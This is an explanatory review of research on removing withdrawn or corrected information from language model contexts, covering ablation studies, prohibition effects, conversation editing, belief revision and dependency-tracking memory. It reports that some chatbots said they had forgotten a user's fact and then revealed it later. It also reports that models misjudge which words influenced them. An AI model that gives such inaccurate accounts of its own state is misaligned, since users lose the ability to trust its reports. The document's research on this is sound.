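The researchers blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, in four models of around 7 billion parameters. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on four tasks, including arithmetic problems and medical questions. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 30%, probably because the larger set included heads that also read useful context. In another test, they replaced the last token's hidden state at a single layer with the one from a clean run. This recovered 98% on average, so nearly all the damage passed through that one state. The replacement is useful for diagnosis but not as a fix, because anyone who has the clean run can just use its answer.

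Kukreja and colleagues did not test corrected or withdrawn statements. The model may handle a withdrawn guess about a time zone differently from a sentence about computers, because the guess is much more closely related to the question. But the result makes it plausible that a long withdrawn passage weakens an answer simply by being there, even when it doesn't shift the answer towards the old value. Comparing the answer with one from a clean run would detect this kind of influence, but counting how often the model repeats the old value would miss it.

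### Telling a model not to mention something

In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people not to think of a white bear and found that this could make the thought more persistent. An instruction to disregard information might affect a language model similarly, since it usually names what the model should ignore. Two studies have looked for this "white bear" effect, and they measured different things.

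Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked at hidden states. They gave models requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", and either added nothing, asked the model to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. They then applied a probe trained to detect the concept, which gives a score between 0 and 1. In a stricter version, the prohibition described the animal without naming it. These are the average scores for that version:

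| Model | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one that was never raised, but harder to detect than a requested one. The gap between forbidden and requested concepts was smaller when the prohibition named the concept. Halfway through Llama's layers, the scores at the relevant tokens were 0.83 when the concept was forbidden, 0.90 when it was requested and 0.26 when it was absent. In a true white bear effect, the forbidden concept would score higher than the requested one, and Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that they did not find this consistently.

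The forbidden concept did score higher than the requested one in a few early layers. In layer 3, the scores at the last token of the prompt were 0.67 for the forbidden concept and 0.37 for the requested one. The wording may explain this, because the prohibition ends with the concept's name ("Do not mention white bear"), while the request ends with "in the description", which puts its last token farther from the name.

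The effect on the models' writing was weak. Texts written under a prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without any mention of it (0.285 against 0.273 on a similarity scale). But texts were closer still, at 0.297, when the model was told not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, so the small increase may have little to do with the forbidden concept. The study reports that the models never named a forbidden concept, but the researchers excluded outputs that did from their analyses of suppression. The results cover 375 texts under the direct prohibition and 408 without one, so the missing 33 may include failures.

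Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open-weight models "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of X as the next word. They report that this probability rebounded in nearly all the models, most strongly when the added text was about the same topic. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or no rebound.

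Their main measure doesn't show that the prohibition caused the rebound. It compares the probability of X at a given distance from the instruction with its probability after the longest added texts:

rebound = log₂ p(X | this length) − average log₂ p(X | longest 5% of lengths)

Both terms come from prompts that forbid X. A positive value means that X is more likely soon after the instruction than long after it, which could happen after any mention of X. The researchers also describe a comparison with prompts that omit the prohibition, but those prompts don't mention X either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of forbidding X from the effect of naming it. A prompt that mentions X without forbidding it would be a better baseline. Ramnauth and Scassellati used one in their study, and the prohibition mostly weakened the concept relative to that baseline.

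Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely. Heads in the early layers tended to suppress the word, while the middle layers contained some heads that strongly promoted it and others that strongly suppressed it. This is causal evidence about which heads affect the word's probability, but the heads that promote a forbidden word may promote any word that appeared recently.

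It is still unclear why a concept stays detectable inside a model that has been told to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model has to keep representing the concept in order to check that it is avoiding it. Their evidence is correlational, and a simpler explanation is that the prompt contains the concept and attention carries it forward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) favours something like this simpler explanation. It reports that a word's representation was stronger when a model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, and suggests that some attention heads attend to all earlier text at a low level whatever the instruction. It proposes, only as a possibility, that the instruction adjusts this level by marking the keys of certain tokens as more or less worth attending to. If this is right, an instruction to disregard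 old information could greatly weaken its representation without ever reducing it to the level of a run in which the information was never in the context.

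## What does removing the information and running again achieve?

Removing old information from the context and running the model again prevents that information from affecting the answer, as long as nothing left in the context reveals it. The new answer can still be wrong. In experiments, models have mostly done better after removal than when they were told to ignore the old text or when the correct information was restated below it. Removal methods differ in how much useful text they discard and how many traces of the old information they leave.

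### What removal guarantees

A model's probabilities for its next answer depend only on its weights and its context. Let r(e) be the text that remains after someone has removed the old statement e and everything that depends on it. If the same text would have remained whatever the statement had said, then for any alternative statement e′

r(e) = r(e′), and so p(y | r(e)) = p(y | r(e′))

The old statement then has no effect on the answer through the context.

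In the server example, deleting "the logs are in UTC" doesn't meet this condition if the assistant's "90 minutes late" stays. Anyone who also sees the log entry (23:30) and the cut-off (22:00 UTC) can work out which time zone the assistant assumed. The user's later messages can also reveal the old statement, as with "How should I explain the delay to the customer?", which only makes sense if the job was late.

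The old assumption can also return from outside the conversation, for example if an assistant with access to files finds it in a report it wrote earlier. Even with a clean context, a model can lack information it needs or make an arithmetic mistake.

### Editing the message or rewinding the conversation

The simplest method is to edit the message that contained the mistake. ChatGPT and Claude let users edit any of their earlier messages, which starts a new branch of the conversation, while Gemini allows edits only to the latest one, as Barry and Hines describe in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026). Suppose the user's original message was:

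```
The server logs are in UTC. The log entry for the job reads 23:30,
and the cut-off for orders is 22:00 UTC. Did the job miss the cut-off?
```

The user changes it to:

```
The server logs are in UTC+2. The log entry for the job reads 23:30,
and the cut-off for orders is 22:00 UTC. Did the job miss the cut-off?
```

The model now answers without the old time zone or its own "90 minutes late" answer in the context. But the new branch also lacks everything useful that came after the original message. If the mistake appears in several messages, the user has to edit the earliest one and send any later requests again.

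Rewinding returns a conversation to an earlier point and leaves the messages before it unchanged. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a user can rewind to any previous message, and the software drops the later ones from the context. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* recommends this over typing a correction when an attempt has failed. In its example, the assistant reads five files and then tries an approach that doesn't work. The user rewinds to just after the file reads and tells the assistant to avoid that approach, explaining why. This keeps the files in the context and removes the failed attempt, but the new message deliberately mentions the attempt, so the second run still includes some information from the first.

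Rewinding a conversation doesn't necessarily undo the assistant's changes to files. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message and can restore the conversation, the code, or both. If the user restores only the conversation, a script that treats the logs as UTC stays on the disk, and the assistant may read it again. Claude Code also can't undo file changes made by shell commands, or most edits by subagents, which are separate copies of the model that handle part of a task. Anthropic advises users to keep a proper version history with a tool such as Git.

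Barry and Hines propose a more ambitious edit, in which a model rewrites the whole conversation. For example, a user who asked about a country's GDP in 2021 can ask the software to change the year to 2022 throughout. The software sends the full transcript and the request to Gemini 2.5, which rewrites both sides of the conversation. In a study with 17 participants, most of them technology professionals, people preferred this to ordinary chat on all five measures, including clarity and ease of use. In three example tasks, an average of 71.4% of the tokens in ordinary chats with corrections were obsolete, and rewriting removed all of them.

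These results cover the transcripts and people's opinions of them, not the accuracy of later answers. The rewriting model has the old conversation in its context while it writes the new one, so the old text can influence the new replies even if none of the old wording remains. *Deep Interaction* (2026) takes a narrower approach, in which the user edits the model's answer instead of describing the mistake. The software compares the two versions and uses the differences to guide a new answer. It processes the deleted passages as well as the new ones, so the model may still see what the user took out.

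### Restarting with a consolidated brief

A user can also open a new conversation and put everything that still holds into one message. The best-known evidence that this helps comes from Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In a comparison condition, the model got all the pieces at once as a list.

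Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information was spread over several messages. When the models got the same pieces in one prompt, they kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the pieces in one prompt and 46.0 in conversation. The conversations even had an advantage, since a correct answer at any point ended the conversation and counted as a success.

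Models often guessed the missing details early, proposed a full solution, and then relied too much on it. The users in this study never said anything false, so the false assumptions came from the models. Performance fell mostly because the models became less consistent. Their best-attempt scores fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

Two further conditions tested whether repeating the information would help. In "recap", the user restated all the pieces in a final message. In "snowball", every message repeated all the earlier pieces. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

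| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Conversation with snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Conversation with recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows most directly compare removing text with restating the facts. In both, the last message the model receives contains all the information. The main difference is that the recap follows a long conversation that includes the model's earlier attempts. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap. Restating the facts helped, but less than a new conversation would have.

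Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. They suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the result to a new chat. The list in their experiment was complete and accurate, but a model's own summary may not be. Lin and colleagues found that summaries often presented open questions as settled, so the user should check the summary for anything that only the assistant said, such as "the job was 90 minutes late".

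Newer models still lose performance in these conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale of 0 to 100, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 16.4. The researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

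### Having a model redact the context

A model can do the removal itself. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed an early version of this. The method has two steps, where x is the original context, x′ the rewritten one and y the answer:

x′ ∼ S2A(x)

y ∼ LLM(x′)

The model is first prompted to extract the part of the text that isn't the user's opinion and to state the question separately. It then answers from the extracted text alone.

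The main test used 200 trivia questions to which the researchers had added a comment, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". The comment suggested a right answer, suggested a wrong one, or rejected the right one. These are the results for LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023:

| Context | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the comment | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
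| Rewritten text added, original kept | 74.5% |
| Rewritten text only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had a comment | 82.0% |

The comments lowered the model's performance by 19.2 percentage points. The instruction recovered just under half of that, and rewriting recovered about nine-tenths. Much of the benefit disappeared when the original text stayed in the context alongside the rewritten version. Christian and Mazor later found a similar problem when they left the original scenario next to a perfect redaction.

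The average overstates how well the instruction worked. When the comment suggested a wrong answer, the instructed model was right only 38% of the time. When it suggested the right answer, the model was right 92% of the time, above the 82% it reached without any comment. Both differences are signs that the comment still influenced the model, but they partly cancel in the average. With rewriting, accuracy stayed close to 82% for all three kinds of comment.

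The same method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy on these problems, unlike in the earlier study by Shi and colleagues.

Rewriting can also remove too much. In another test, the model commented on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written. On a five-point scale of objectivity, its comments scored 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the rewriting also reduced the influence of slanted language in the argument itself. That may be welcome in a neutral review, but it goes beyond removing the user's remark. They also found that weaker models made copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem.

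To remove a withdrawn assumption, the rewriting prompt would have to name it and ask the model to remove anything that follows from it too. The model that rewrites the text still reads the old statement, so this method can't offer the same guarantee as deleting the text by hand. But a user who can read the rewritten version can check it before the second step.

### Asking a fresh copy

Another option is to leave the conversation as it is and send the question to a copy of the model that hasn't seen it. Claude Code does this with subagents. Each subagent starts with an empty context, works on its task, and returns only a final report. Anthropic recommends them for work that produces a lot of text the main assistant won't need again, and suggests using one to check finished work against a written specification.

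After a correction, a user could have a subagent check the log script against a specification containing the line "the logs are in UTC+2". The main conversation keeps its useful history, and the subagent works without the old assumption. But the main assistant often writes the subagent's instructions and may pass the old assumption on, much as Christian and Mazor's models left clues to people's gender in their redacted prompts. The assistant also still has the old text in its context when it reads the subagent's report, so the user should read the report too.

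### Leaving out the assistant's earlier replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs its own earlier replies at all. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the same messages from real chatbot conversations, with a different amount of history each time. GPT-5 then compared the answers.

Replacing each of the assistant's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered answer quality slightly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot. Shortened histories did well partly because 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. In arithmetic conversations from Laban and Hayashi's dataset, removing the assistant's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

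The study also measured what it calls context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one case, a user had code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and asked for code that used t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. With the earlier reply removed, it wrote correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations and found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%), spread across 59 conversations.

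Huang and colleagues then replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. For the three most common kinds of pollution, all 96 cases disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies caused the problem, not the length of the conversation. But a judge looking for mistakes carried over from earlier replies will find fewer once those replies are gone. Some cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with its original history. The 14.3% figure depends on a model's judgement, although the researchers checked some cases by hand.

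Li and colleagues measured the effect on success instead. They replayed 2,973 conversations from the five-model comparison with the same user messages, but replaced all the assistant's replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100, but there were large changes in both directions. Among the conversations graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to outside software and fell by 13 on coding, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping.

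The researchers tested whether shorter contexts explained the gains by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the long replacements raised scores by 6.8 points and the short ones by 6.9.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure may overstate how many failures come from a single faulty reply, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and had chosen conversations with poor results, which could improve by chance on a second attempt. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Most individual replacements made no difference, and about one in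 ten made the result worse. If a user knows which reply went wrong, it therefore makes sense to remove that reply and what follows from it, and keep the rest.

### Finding the faulty turn

A user may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake entered the conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces a method called Loci for this problem. Loci treats each exchange as a requirement that rules out some of the things the user might want. If the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci estimates the probability that each recorded requirement wrongly ruled out the right answer.

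Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user wants a direct flight, for under £200, leaving before 6 p.m. The user rejects the only flight that meets all three requirements. Flight A leaves too late but meets the other two, and flight B leaves on time but is neither direct nor under £200. If the assistant records each requirement correctly 90% of the time, Loci can multiply 0.9 for every requirement a flight meets and 0.1 for every one it breaks:

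A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

B: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

After scaling these to add up to 1, A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.1. The score for each requirement is the total probability of the flights it rules out:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), over all x that requirement i rules out

The departure time gets a score of 0.9 and the other two requirements get 0.1 each, so the assistant probably misunderstood the time. Loci deletes requirements with high scores, asks the user about those with middle scores, and keeps those with low scores.

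The researchers tested this on guessing games and on dialogues about bookings such as hotels. The table gives the average number of extra questions, checks and wrong guesses before the assistant found the right answer:

| Method | Game with planted mistakes | Game in free conversation | Booking dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check the latest requirement first | 13.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
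| Loci | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

A full restart was very inefficient in the games because it discarded every correct answer the assistant had collected. In the booking dialogues, where the assistant could quickly ask for the details again, restarting took fewer steps than checking. The restart kept only the fact that the first guess was wrong, so these results aren't evidence against restarting with a good brief.

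Llama 3.1 8B was also poor at finding its own mistakes. When it both played the game and ranked its likely errors, recovery took much longer than with Loci, which cut the average number of steps by 41.1% under the same checking procedure. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the model to misinterpret an answer may also stop it from noticing the error. A larger model might do better.

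Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, which is realistic for flights and time zones but not for an essay. It also assumes that the user's wishes don't change, so it doesn't cover users who change their minds, though they usually know which earlier statement to withdraw.

### What current tools remove

The automatic clearing described in Anthropic's *Context editing* is poorly suited to what a user needs after a correction. Once a conversation passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the software can replace the oldest tool results with a note, keeping the three most recent results. It selects results by age, so it keeps a wrong result from the last search while clearing an older, correct one. It also keeps the assistant's requests to the tools by default, and a request such as "find jobs after 22:00 in the UTC logs" would still contain the old assumption.

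Compaction replaces the history with a summary that the model writes. Under Anthropic's default prompt for one version, the summary should include decisions, the reasons for them and approaches that failed. This is useful for continuing a task, but the summary may preserve a withdrawn assumption as a decision. Claude Code users can tell the model what to focus on and what to drop. Anthropic warns that automatic compaction can lose details when the model can't predict what the user will ask next, and that it happens when the context is longest and the model therefore performs worst. When a user summarises part of a session from the rewind menu, the original messages stay in the saved transcript, where Claude can still look them up.

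An assumption can also persist in the model's reasoning. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. On the newest models, editing an earlier message can invalidate the reasoning in every later turn. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the service rejects requests that include invalidated reasoning unless the developer has chosen to have it dropped. Dropping it is the right choice after a correction, because the model produced that reasoning with the old message in its context.

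Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% in a test of multi-step search. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model save notes in files, raised the improvement to 39%. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84%. These are the company's own figures, announced alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they measure performance on long tasks, not recovery from a false assumption. Memory files can make such an assumption harder to remove because they carry over into new conversations.

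### Checking that the influence is gone

Asking the model whether the old information still affects it is not a reliable check. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the text a model had already written and recorded which deletions changed its most likely next word. They then asked the same model whether deleting each of those words would make a difference. Depending on the model and the question set, the two Qwen models wrongly said no for 31.3% to 79.7% of the words, and the two Gemma models did so for 10.7% to 46.4%.

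Many of these words were minor ones such as "and". People who reviewed a sample of the words that one Qwen model had dismissed agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. A model may be better at recognising the influence of a whole sentence about time zones. But the result shows that a model's claim that something didn't influence it is weak evidence, because deleting the text can show that it did.

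A better check is to compare the model's answers with those from a clean run, where the context never held the old statement. After a manual edit or a rewind, the user may only need to confirm that the remaining context matches the clean one word for word and that the model can't get the old statement from files or memory. If the context includes a summary, a rewritten history or a brief written by a model, the user needs to compare answers, because a trace of the old statement may be hard to see in the text.

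The test needs several answers from each context. Suppose the assistant says "late" in 5 of 20 answers after the old conversation has been condensed, and in 1 of 20 clean runs. If p and q are the two shares and n is the number of answers from each context, the standard error of the difference is

√( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ) = √( 0.25 × 0.75/20 + 0.05 × 0.95/20 ) ≈ 0.11

The difference of 0.20 is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. If each set had 100 answers with the same shares, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the difference would be clear evidence that the old assumption still has some effect. Even if the assistant never says "late" in 20 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a script or a report, the user can count a specific trace of the old assumption in the same way, such as how many versions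 fail to subtract the two hours.

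## Which later conclusions must go with a withdrawn premise?

A conclusion that depends on a withdrawn premise should go too, unless it has another reason that still holds. Applying this rule requires a record of what each conclusion depends on, which an ordinary conversation doesn't contain. Language models often fail to work out these dependencies, especially when nobody says explicitly that an earlier statement no longer holds. Software that stores the dependencies can do much better, as long as they are recorded correctly.

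### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM is the standard theory of how a rational reasoner should change its beliefs. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. This is an idealisation, because K holds what the reasoner is committed to believing, which is usually more than it actually believes (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

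The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. If Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, then

expansion: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

contraction: K ÷ p is a part of K that does not contain p

revision: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The last line is the Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, in the form given in *ZX-Calculus* (2026). To accept p, the reasoner first gives up enough of K that the rest no longer implies p is false, then adds p.

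In the server example, let p be "the logs are in UTC+2". The old set contains "the logs are in UTC", which implies that p is false. A proper revision removes that sentence before adding p. But a user who types the correction at the end of the conversation only adds p, which is expansion. In classical logic, expansion by a conflicting belief makes the whole set inconsistent, as *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) notes, and every sentence follows from an inconsistent set. Language models don't conclude everything from a contradiction in this way. Given two conflicting time zones, a strong model usually picks the newer one. But it still has to do the contraction itself each time it answers, and it has to drop the conclusions that depended on the old time zone as well as the old time zone itself.

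AGM's basic postulates don't determine whether a conclusion must go when its premise is withdrawn. Suppose a reasoner believes u, "the logs are in UTC", and the rule u → l, where l is "the job ran late". It therefore also believes l. If it then withdraws u, it could keep the rule and drop l, or it could keep l. Both results satisfy all six basic postulates for contraction, because the belief set K lists l alongside u without recording that l came from u. Almeida and Casals (2026) write in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory leaves the choice to a ranking of how firmly the reasoner holds each belief, and gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from. They add that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

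A correction can contradict a conclusion drawn from the old premise. Given the log entry and the cut-off, "The logs are in UTC+2" contradicts "the job ran late", so a revision that keeps those two facts has to drop the conclusion. A retraction such as "I was guessing about UTC" contradicts nothing, so only a record of reasons can show that the conclusion has lost its support.

A conversation has no such record. The conclusion "The job ran 90 minutes late" appears in the transcript in the same form as something the user observed.

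### Storing the reason for each belief

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system offered a solution to this in 1979, before AGM existed. It stores justifications with each belief, and each justification is a list of other beliefs that support it. In the simplest version, a belief is IN if every belief in at least one of its justifications is IN, and OUT otherwise. OUT means that the system has no reason to hold the belief, not that the belief is false. When a premise goes OUT, the system finds every belief with a justification that includes it, marks that belief OUT if no other justification holds, and repeats the check for the beliefs that depend on that one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, call this dependency-directed retraction.

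Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 stores the reasons differently. Each belief a carries a label that lists the alternative sets of assumptions from which it follows:

L(a) = {S₁, …, Sₘ}

If someone withdraws the assumptions in a set D, the belief survives as long as at least one Sᵢ has no member in D. The system can check this from the label without retracing the steps. It can also hold rival assumptions at the same time, such as "UTC" and "UTC+2", and compare their consequences.

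### The server logs as a dependency graph

Suppose the conversation about the server logs went a little further. The assistant concluded that the job ran late, and from this that the company missed some orders. A monitoring tool also reported that the disk was 98% full. Leaving out the log entry and the cut-off, which nobody doubts, the dependencies are:

```
logs are in UTC  -->  job ran late  -->  orders were missed

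disk was 98% full
```

The user now learns that the statement about UTC was a guess. There are three obvious ways to delete it:

| Statement | Delete one sentence | Delete it and its dependants | Delete everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs are in UTC | gone | gone | gone |
| Job ran late | stays | gone | gone |
| Orders were missed | stays | gone | gone |
| Disk was 98% full | stays | stays | gone |

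The first method deletes too little. The third deletes too much, because the disk may be the real problem. The second is right here, but only because the two conclusions have no other support. If a customer had also written to say that her order never went through, the label for "orders were missed" would be

{ {logs are in UTC}, {customer's message} }

The second set doesn't include the time zone, so the conclusion should stay even though "job ran late" is removed. A rule that deletes everything derived from the time zone would remove the conclusion too.

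### Deleting a fact from a chat history

Commercial chatbots mostly offer the first and third methods. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three of them. ChatGPT brought up a fact again after the user had asked it to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, but the fact was still in the chat history and Copilot referred to it later. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies to those prompts can still reveal the information. In the running example, a user deletes the messages that mention living in Paris, but two later replies still reveal where the user lives.

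Ohrimenko proposes a strict rule for what else to delete. A message m taints every reply that the model wrote with m in its context, and those replies taint later ones in the same way:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

Limiting the model to recent messages doesn't solve this problem. In one test, the model saw only the last five messages, which no longer included the user's original statement of their location. Its final reply still revealed the location because an earlier reply had carried the information forward.

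The rule can delete more than necessary because it treats everything in the context as a reason for the reply, whether or not the model used it. In an ordinary chat, each reply has the whole conversation so far in its context, so the rule would remove every reply after the withdrawn statement, including any that mentioned the full disk. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces these deletions by limiting what the model reads. For each question, it retrieves at most five earlier messages similar to the question and records which ones it used. Deleting a message then removes only the replies that the record connects to it.

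The experiments used two small OpenAI models. Users shared facts, asked for some of them to be deleted, and then asked questions about those facts. The table gives the percentage of these questions that the models still answered correctly, so lower is better:

| Setup | Personal facts, GPT-4.1-nano | Personal facts, GPT-5-nano | Author profiles, GPT-4.1-nano | Author profiles, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
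| No memory of the conversation | 1 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Full history and a request to delete | 96 | 98.5 | 70 | 95 |
| DeLLM | 2.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

The request to delete a fact barely helped. GPT-5-nano's score on the author profiles rose from 89% before the request to 95% after it, possibly because the request repeated the fact and moved it closer to the question. DeLLM came close to a model that had never seen the facts, and its answers about everything else didn't get worse.

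Searching for messages similar to the withdrawn fact was a poor substitute for tracking dependencies. On 20 sets of personal facts, a loose search cut correct answers about deleted facts to 9%, but also cut correct answers about the other facts from 100% to 86%. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, the search had to be so loose that only 25.8% of answers about the other facts were still correct.

DeLLM retrieves a few messages instead of reading everything. Even before any deletions, this lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on a set of shorter conversations, although it raised accuracy on the longer author profiles. DeLLM also doesn't track links between a user's messages. "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to the Seine" both reveal the city, but the graph doesn't connect them because the second isn't a reply to anything. The test requests also named the exact fact to delete, which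 real users often won't do.

### Do models find the dependants themselves?

A model could in principle work out what a new fact undermines without using a stored graph. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. For example, a user might say that they cycle to work and, many sessions later, mention a broken leg. Each scenario comes with three questions. The first tests whether the model recognises that the old information is out of date. The second assumes the old information is still true, to test whether the model objects. The third asks for help with something the change affects, without mentioning the change.

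In May 2026, Chao and colleagues reported that the best model answered 55.2% of questions correctly. This figure averages results over three kinds of question and two kinds of conflict, according to the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. Models that recognised an outdated memory often failed to act on the new situation, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old one. Conflicts that spread from one fact to others were especially hard. Failure to find the new information doesn't explain all of these errors. In a set of cases where the memory system LightMem had retrieved the new evidence, it still gave advice that ignored that evidence 78.6% of the time, according to *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

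STALE requires a model to infer the dependencies from everyday knowledge, whereas *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) states them explicitly. The model gets a list of planned actions, the premises each one needs, and any alternatives. After each event, such as an expired permit or a corrected report, the model must choose one of eight options for every action. If action A needs premise p, action B needs either p or q, and action C needs neither, then losing p should make the model withdraw A and leave B and C alone.

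The study tested three open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 350 scenarios with three versions of the prompt. In every condition, the models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have withdrawn. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none under the main prompt. Only one of the 3,150 episodes matched the correct policy completely.

The complete-match and recall figures both slightly understate how well the models did. A complete match requires every decision and every report of a suspicious event in the episode to be right, and individual decisions were right about half the time. Recall counts only the option "withdraw", and Qwen2.5-7B often chose to verify or decline an action instead. Under the main prompt, it attempted a forbidden action in 31 to 50% of episodes, compared with 78 to 95% for the other two models. But it was also worse at continuing with unaffected actions, so it was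 generally cautious rather than selective.

Training helped a lot. After about 12,300 examples, Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 63 to 86% of the actions it should have. The choice of examples also seems to matter. A version trained on simpler scenarios withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid alternative, while the main version withdrew none of them. The version trained on simpler scenarios had apparently learned to withdraw any action connected to the withdrawn premise. There was only one model of each kind, so the difference could have other causes.

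A stronger model can trace dependencies when someone has written them down. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o 64 problems in which one step of an investigation was withdrawn, and asked which later steps depended on it. GPT-4o was exactly right on all 64 when it saw only the relevant chain, and on 61 when it saw an outline of the whole case, at 51,000 tokens. Looking only at direct dependants gave the complete answer on 13. In the server example, that shortcut would catch "job ran late" and miss "orders were missed". NAQD-Env's results may therefore reflect the limits of small models more than the difficulty of the task. For strong models, the harder part is probably noticing links that nobody has written down.

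### Memory systems that track dependencies

Several recent systems keep a truth maintenance graph for a language model's memory. They differ most in where the links come from.

In Wang and colleagues' system, PACMI, human annotators supply the links between memories and the conclusions that depend on them. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI follows these links. It marks claims that the old memory supported as needing a check, and decisions based on those claims as history only. PACMI deletes nothing, so if a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the assistant stops recommending restaurants in Sydney but can still say where the user used to live. A method that had a model rewrite old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

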